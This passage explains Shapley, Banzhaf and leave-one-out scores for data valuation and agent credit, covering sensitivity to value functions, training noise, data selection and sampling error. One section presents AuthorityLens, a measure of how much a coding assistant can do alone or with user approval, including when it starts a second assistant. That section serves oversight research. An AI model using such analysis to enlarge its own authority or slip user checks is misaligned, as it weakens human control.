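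Even accurate credit may be a poor measure of how much an agent controls. Jiang and colleagues inserted errors into agents' work in four other kinds of team. For medium and strong errors, the damage to the team's score had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the agents' credit, but some agents that had contributed little to the answer could still ruin it.

### Authority that nobody has to share

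A team's reward is a fixed amount to divide, but its authority isn't always. Suppose that either of two agents can delete a company's files without the other's help. Taking away one agent's access would not reduce what the other can do. The Shapley value still gives each agent 1/2, the same as if every deletion needed both of them.

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, propose a measure that separates the two cases. They start with a list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder. For each outcome, they find every group of agents and people that can bring it about and that needs all its members to do so. These are the minimal winning coalitions of voting theory. For each outcome,

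authority of an agent = 1 / size of the smallest such group that contains the agent

An agent that belongs to no such group gets zero. An agent's overall score is its average over all outcomes, and the scores of different agents need not add up to 1.

| Score of each agent | Either can act alone | Both must act together |
|---|---|---|
| AuthorityLens | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
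| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values cannot distinguish these cases, for the same reason that they cannot distinguish redundant agents from necessary ones. Leave-one-out can, but it measures whether an agent's absence would prevent the outcome, so it gives zero to both agents when each can act alone.

If either A alone or B and C together can act, AuthorityLens gives A a score of 1 and B and C 1/2 each. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as in the medical diagnosis. Those are reasonable shares of 10 points, but 2/3 would be an odd measure of A's authority, since A can act without anyone's permission.

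The measure was applied to several coding assistants, using a list of 599 outcomes. When OpenAI's Codex must ask for approval, it can produce 318 of them alone and another 279 together with the user. Its score is therefore (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764. With full access, it can produce all 599 alone and scores 1.

With one assistant and one user, the assistant's Shapley value would also be 0.764. The measures diverge when the assistant starts a second assistant with the same permissions. Under AuthorityLens, the first assistant stays at 0.764, the new one also gets 0.764, and the user stays at 0.233. By the formulas, the first assistant's Shapley value would fall to 0.343 and the user's would rise to 0.311. Yet the first assistant can still do everything it could do before, and the user has no new way to stop it. Someone using the Shapley value to check the system's safety would therefore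 wrongly conclude that adding an agent had weakened the first assistant and strengthened the user.

AuthorityLens also avoids the donation and bloc paradoxes when applied to a weighted vote. Chen, Jing and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from the definition. A voter's score depends only on the smallest winning group in which that voter has a swing. A donation never gives the donor a new swing, so it cannot make that group smaller. A merged voter can take the place of either of its parts in any group, so it scores at least as high as each part did. The measure also never ranks a lighter voter above a heavier one, because the heavier voter can always replace the lighter one.

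The measure would be a poor way to divide money. An owner could double the total score by cloning an agent that can act alone, without adding any ability. The measure also doesn't depend on how many ways an agent has to act. An assistant that needs one particular reviewer's approval scores 1/2, and so does an assistant that can ask any of ten reviewers until one agrees.

Chen, Jing and colleagues acknowledge that they measure what is possible, not how likely or harmful it is, and that they count every reviewer as a separate participant, even a careless one. A reviewer that approves every request would therefore cut the assistant's score from 1 to 1/2, even though it would never stop the assistant.

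## How much do the scores depend on the value function and on noise?

A legislature fixes its voting rule before anyone measures power under it, but in machine learning the analyst who calculates the scores also chooses the value function, and several choices may suit the same task. Diehl and Wilson point out that ordinary training determines only what the algorithm does with the full dataset. Most semivalues also need a value for every smaller coalition, including many that nobody would use to train a model.

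### Three choices that change the scores

Small coalitions often have no obvious value. If an analyst fits a linear regression with 100 input variables to a dataset of 1,000 records, the standard method has no unique solution for coalitions of fewer than 100 records. The analyst could switch to a method that works with little data, or treat the model as untrained for all such coalitions. By default, the software package opendataval ignores coalitions of fewer than five records, whatever the dataset or model.

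The scores also depend on the scale of the performance measure. Mean squared error and its square root always agree on which of two models is better, but they can disagree on which of two records scores higher. Here is an example with three records, A, B and C.

| Training data | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 8 |
| B | 81 | 9 |
| A and C | 25 | 5 |
| B and C | 9 | 3 |

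With three players, A's Shapley value minus B's is the average of two differences, the value of A alone minus that of B alone and the value of A with C minus that of B with C. The Banzhaf value gives the same result. Under squared error, A leads by (17 − 16) / 2 = 0.5. Under the square root, B leads by (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. If the analyst keeps squared error but treats models trained on one record as untrained, B leads by 8. Leave-one-out ranks B first in all three cases, because it ignores the single-record models and its ranking doesn't change when the scale changes, as long as the order of models stays the same.

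The third choice is how to weigh different kinds of error. A common measure for classifiers is

net benefit = true positive rate − [p / (1 − p)] × false positive rate

where a higher p makes false alarms more costly. A record that raises the true positive rate by 6 points and the false positive rate by 5 is worth 1 point when p is 0.5 and −1.5 points when p is 0.6.

Diehl and Wilson varied one choice at a time on three classification and two regression datasets. On the credit dataset, changing the size below which a model counts as untrained could move the median record's Shapley payment by about five times the average payment, and some records' payments by up to 15 times. This change affected Banzhaf rankings much less, since the Banzhaf value gives small coalitions little weight, but they were about as unstable as Shapley rankings when the scale or the cost of errors changed. Across all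 the tests, if a filter dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of records, 2 to 5 per cent of records would be kept under one value function but dropped under another. These figures compare each record's own best and worst cases, so no single change moves every record that far.

### Choosing a value function to favour someone

An analyst who wants to favour one data owner can try several defensible value functions and report whichever gives that owner the highest score. This takes little extra computation, because the analyst can often reuse the models already trained to compute the scores.

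Allowing more combinations of choices doesn't make the search much harder. An owner's total score is a weighted sum of coalition values, so the analyst can pick the most favourable treatment for coalitions of one record, then for coalitions of two, and so on. With ten sizes and three treatments for each, this takes 30 comparisons instead of 59,049. The weight on false alarms is even easier to exploit, because the owner's total changes linearly with it, so the best choice is always at one end of the permitted range. Diehl and Wilson also found that an analyst could raise the total of a randomly chosen group, since its members' gains and losses did not cancel out.

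An honest analyst can run the same search to find out how much the scores could change. For payments, Diehl and Wilson suggest that the parties agree on the value function or that regulators limit the choice. An agreement would be most convincing if it were made before anyone had seen the scores.

### Rankings under different metrics

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, measured how much rankings change when the analyst replaces accuracy with another metric. The alternatives included the F1 score, which combines how many positive cases a classifier finds with how reliable its positive predictions are, and log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes. They used 100 training records from each of eight datasets, with the same models and sampled orders of joining for every metric. The table shows rank correlations for six of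 the datasets, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-loss, Shapley | Accuracy and log-loss, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
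| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

Switching from accuracy to F1 changed Banzhaf rankings less than Shapley rankings on every dataset except Pol. But the correlation between Banzhaf rankings under accuracy and under log-loss was at most 0.38 on all eight datasets. The Banzhaf value therefore protects against some changes of metric but not others.

Tamine and colleagues explain the first result geometrically. Accuracy depends on two numbers: the share of test examples that the model correctly labels positive, and the share that it labels positive, correctly or not. F1 depends on the same two numbers and is at least approximately a weighted sum of them. Each record has a score for each number, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. A metric is then a direction on the plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. If the points lie close to one line through the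 origin, most rotations of the direction leave the ranking unchanged. Banzhaf scores usually lay close to such a line. On the Titanic data, the two numbers moved together most strongly in medium-sized coalitions, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight. The explanation doesn't cover log-loss, which depends on the model's confidence as well as its labels.

### Noise from training

Even a fixed value function can return different numbers for the same records. Neural networks usually start from random settings and process their data in random order, so two training runs can produce models with different accuracies.

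Wang and Jia scored CIFAR-10 photographs in five runs that differed only in this randomness. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. With leave-one-out and the Shapley value, fewer than a tenth of the photographs in the top half stayed there in all five runs, compared with about 6 per cent if the photographs were shuffled at random.

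Their theory rests on the safety margin, which is the smallest total noise in the coalition values that can reverse the order of two records, i and j. It covers pairs where, at every coalition size, adding i instead of j raises the value by at least τ on average. The total noise is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the coalition values. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. With n records, it is 2^(n/2 − 1) times the margin of leave-one-out.

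The table gives the margins relative to leave-one-out. The last column, calculated from the same formulas, shows the typical error in the difference between two records' scores if each coalition's accuracy has an independent error of one percentage point.

| Score | Margin, 10 records | Margin, 20 records | Typical error, 20 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | 1 | 1 | 1.41 points |
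| Shapley value | 5.8 | 13 | 0.11 points |
| Banzhaf value | 16 | 512 | 0.003 points |

Leave-one-out compares two records using only two coalition values. With 20 records, the Banzhaf value compares them using 524,288 coalition values, all weighted equally, so independent errors almost cancel. The Shapley value uses the same coalition values but puts a nineteenth of the weight on just two of them, which come from the models trained on each of the two records alone.

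The theorem assumes that record i is better than record j at every coalition size. If two records differ mainly in small coalitions, the Banzhaf value is less noisy, but the difference between their scores is also smaller. Stability also doesn't prove accuracy, since a score that ranked records alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

Wang and Jia therefore tested whether the scores were useful on 13 datasets. When they trained models on high-scoring records more often, Banzhaf scores gave the highest or joint-highest accuracy on 11. The lead over the Shapley value was at most 2.4 percentage points. In another test, they mislabelled a tenth of the records and flagged the tenth with the lowest scores. They caught more of the errors with the Banzhaf value than with the Shapley value on eight datasets, fewer on four and the same number on one. On CIFAR-10, about 22 per cent of the records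 flagged using the Banzhaf value were mislabelled, compared with 15 per cent for the Shapley value and 10 per cent for random flagging. The Banzhaf value's greater stability therefore helped, but less than one might expect from the rank correlations.

### Do the scores help to choose training data?

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows why taking the highest-scoring data can fail for a buyer with a limited budget. Suppose a test set covers three topics equally and there are three data owners.

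| | Each owner covers a different topic | Owners 1 and 2 both cover topics A and B, owner 3 covers C |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each owner | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Value of owners 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Value of owners 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The scores are the same in both cases, but the buyer's choice of two owners matters only in the second. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any list of Shapley values and any two candidate subsets, one value function with those Shapley values favours the first subset and another favours the second. Without further knowledge of the value function, using the scores to choose between the subsets is no better than guessing. The result extends to the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out.

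Some datasets supply that knowledge. If replacing a mislabelled record with a clean one never makes a model worse, the clean records score at least as high as the mislabelled ones, by the same reasoning as the dominance postulate in voting. Wang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. On clean data, the records with the highest Shapley values did slightly better or worse than an average random selection, even though the researchers used 40,000 model evaluations to estimate the scores. When they flipped many of the labels, the same method matched or beat the best of 50,000 random selections.

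*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) finds the same pattern and proposes a remedy called NASH, which calculates a separate set of Shapley values for each test example. To score a selection, NASH adds up the chosen records' values on each example and gives the example a credit of 1 − e^(−λx), where x is the sum and λ is a positive constant. The credit grows more slowly as x rises, so records that help with examples the selection doesn't yet cover add more credit. NASH builds the selection one record at a time, each time adding the record that raises the total credit most.

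In the second case above, owners 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 1/2 on each of topics A and B, and owner 3 has a value of 1 on topic C. With λ = 1 and one test example per topic, owners 1 and 2 together get a credit of 1.26, and owners 1 and 3 get 1.42. NASH therefore selects the better pair, owners 1 and 3, although all three owners have the same overall score.

In the paper's main tests on natural data, which included training the language model Llama-2-7B, NASH beat both random selection and the ordinary Shapley ranking at every selection size. It also improved selections based on Banzhaf values, which by themselves were sometimes no better than random. Averaging the scores over the test set had removed information that was useful for selection.

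Scores can also help when the buyer sees only noisy versions of the data. In *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025), random selection did not reliably reach a target accuracy of 69.6 per cent within 100 rounds unless the buyer took nearly all the records. Choosing the 60 per cent of records with the highest Shapley values reached it after about 25 rounds. But the buyer had to collect every record during those rounds to estimate the scores, so the comparison overstates the advantage of the Shapley method.

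### The cost of exact scores

Evaluating every coalition becomes impractical as the number of players grows. Kempinski and Kachman (2025) note in *InfluenceNet* that 20 players form 1,048,576 coalitions. At one second of training per coalition, evaluating them all takes 12 days, and each additional player doubles the time.

Zhang and colleagues calculate exact Banzhaf values for their nearest-neighbour classifier in time proportional to nk², where n is the number of training points and k is the number of neighbours that vote. This is fast enough for large datasets. If the neighbours have different weights, the problem is #P-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Kempinski and Kachman instead train a neural network on 200,000 random games to predict the indices. They label the games with estimates from 10,000 random samples, so the network also learns from any errors in those estimates.

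Most researchers rely on sampling. A simple method averages one player's marginal contributions to random coalitions, whereas Wang and Jia's method uses every sampled coalition for every player:

estimated Banzhaf value of i = average value of coalitions with i − average value of coalitions without i

In the earlier game [3; 2, 1, 1], three of the four coalitions with A win and none of the four without A do, so A gets 3/4 - 0 = 3/4. Two of the four coalitions with B win and one of the four without B does, so B gets 2/4 - 1/4 = 1/4. These values are exact because the example uses all eight coalitions. With a random sample, the method needs about n times fewer evaluations than the simple method for the same guarantee. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue has an estimator of this kind.

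### How large a sample?

Wang and Jia's method reuses every coalition, but it can give a dummy a nonzero score because it compares two different groups of coalitions, whose averages differ by chance. The simple method gives a dummy exactly zero if training isn't random, because every contribution it measures is zero.

Suppose that 1,000 records raise a model's accuracy from 50 to 92 per cent. The average Shapley value is then 0.042 percentage points, and on a typical learning curve the average Banzhaf value is no higher. Suppose also that an analyst trains 1,000 models on random coalitions of records, and that their accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point. The estimated score of a dummy, a record that contributes nothing, then has a typical error of 2 × 1 / √1,000, or about 0.06 points. A dummy can therefore easily score higher than the average useful record.

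The order of records with similar values is just as unreliable. If two records' true Banzhaf values differ by 0.03 points, this sample puts them in the wrong order about 37 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that all 1,000 estimates are within 0.02 points of the true values, the analyst would need about 165,000 models. Halving that error would take four times as many.

Larger datasets and markets make this harder because individual scores shrink. Under Tamine and colleagues' formula for data markets, a given dataset's Shapley value falls about sevenfold when the number of owners grows from 100 to 1,000. If the contributions vary as much as before, keeping the same relative accuracy would take about 48 times as many sampled contributions per owner.

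### Is it a paradox or an estimation error?

Sampling error can make a paradox seem to occur when it doesn't. In the earlier game [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1], the first voter's Banzhaf value fell from 9/16 to 8/16 after it gave away a vote. If an analyst estimates each value from 100 random coalitions, drawn separately before and after the donation, the estimate will rise in about one comparison out of six. This rise would look like a donation paradox, which the Banzhaf value cannot have.

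For a small game, the best check is to calculate the scores exactly, which can take less computation than sampling. Ten voters form only 1,024 coalitions, whereas Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives about 30,000 random coalitions per voter as enough to guarantee their Banzhaf values to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. If training is random, the analyst should also average several runs for each coalition. A small game can prove that an effect is possible under a given value function, but not that it occurred in a larger system.

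In a large game, the analyst should use the same coalitions and the same random settings before and after the change. In the donation example, this removes the false paradox, because the donor had every one of its remaining swings before the donation too. After a merger, the analyst can reuse the coalitions that contain both merged players or neither.

The next step is to repeat the whole comparison with new coalitions and new training runs, and to calculate a confidence interval for the change itself. Suppose a donor's share changes by 1.2, 0.4, 2.1, −0.3 and 1.6 percentage points in five repeats. The average gain is 1 point, and the share rises in four of the five repeats. But the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2, so the gain could still be due to chance. If more repeats give an interval that excludes zero, the analyst can test whether the effect persists with a different metric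 or a different treatment of small coalitions.
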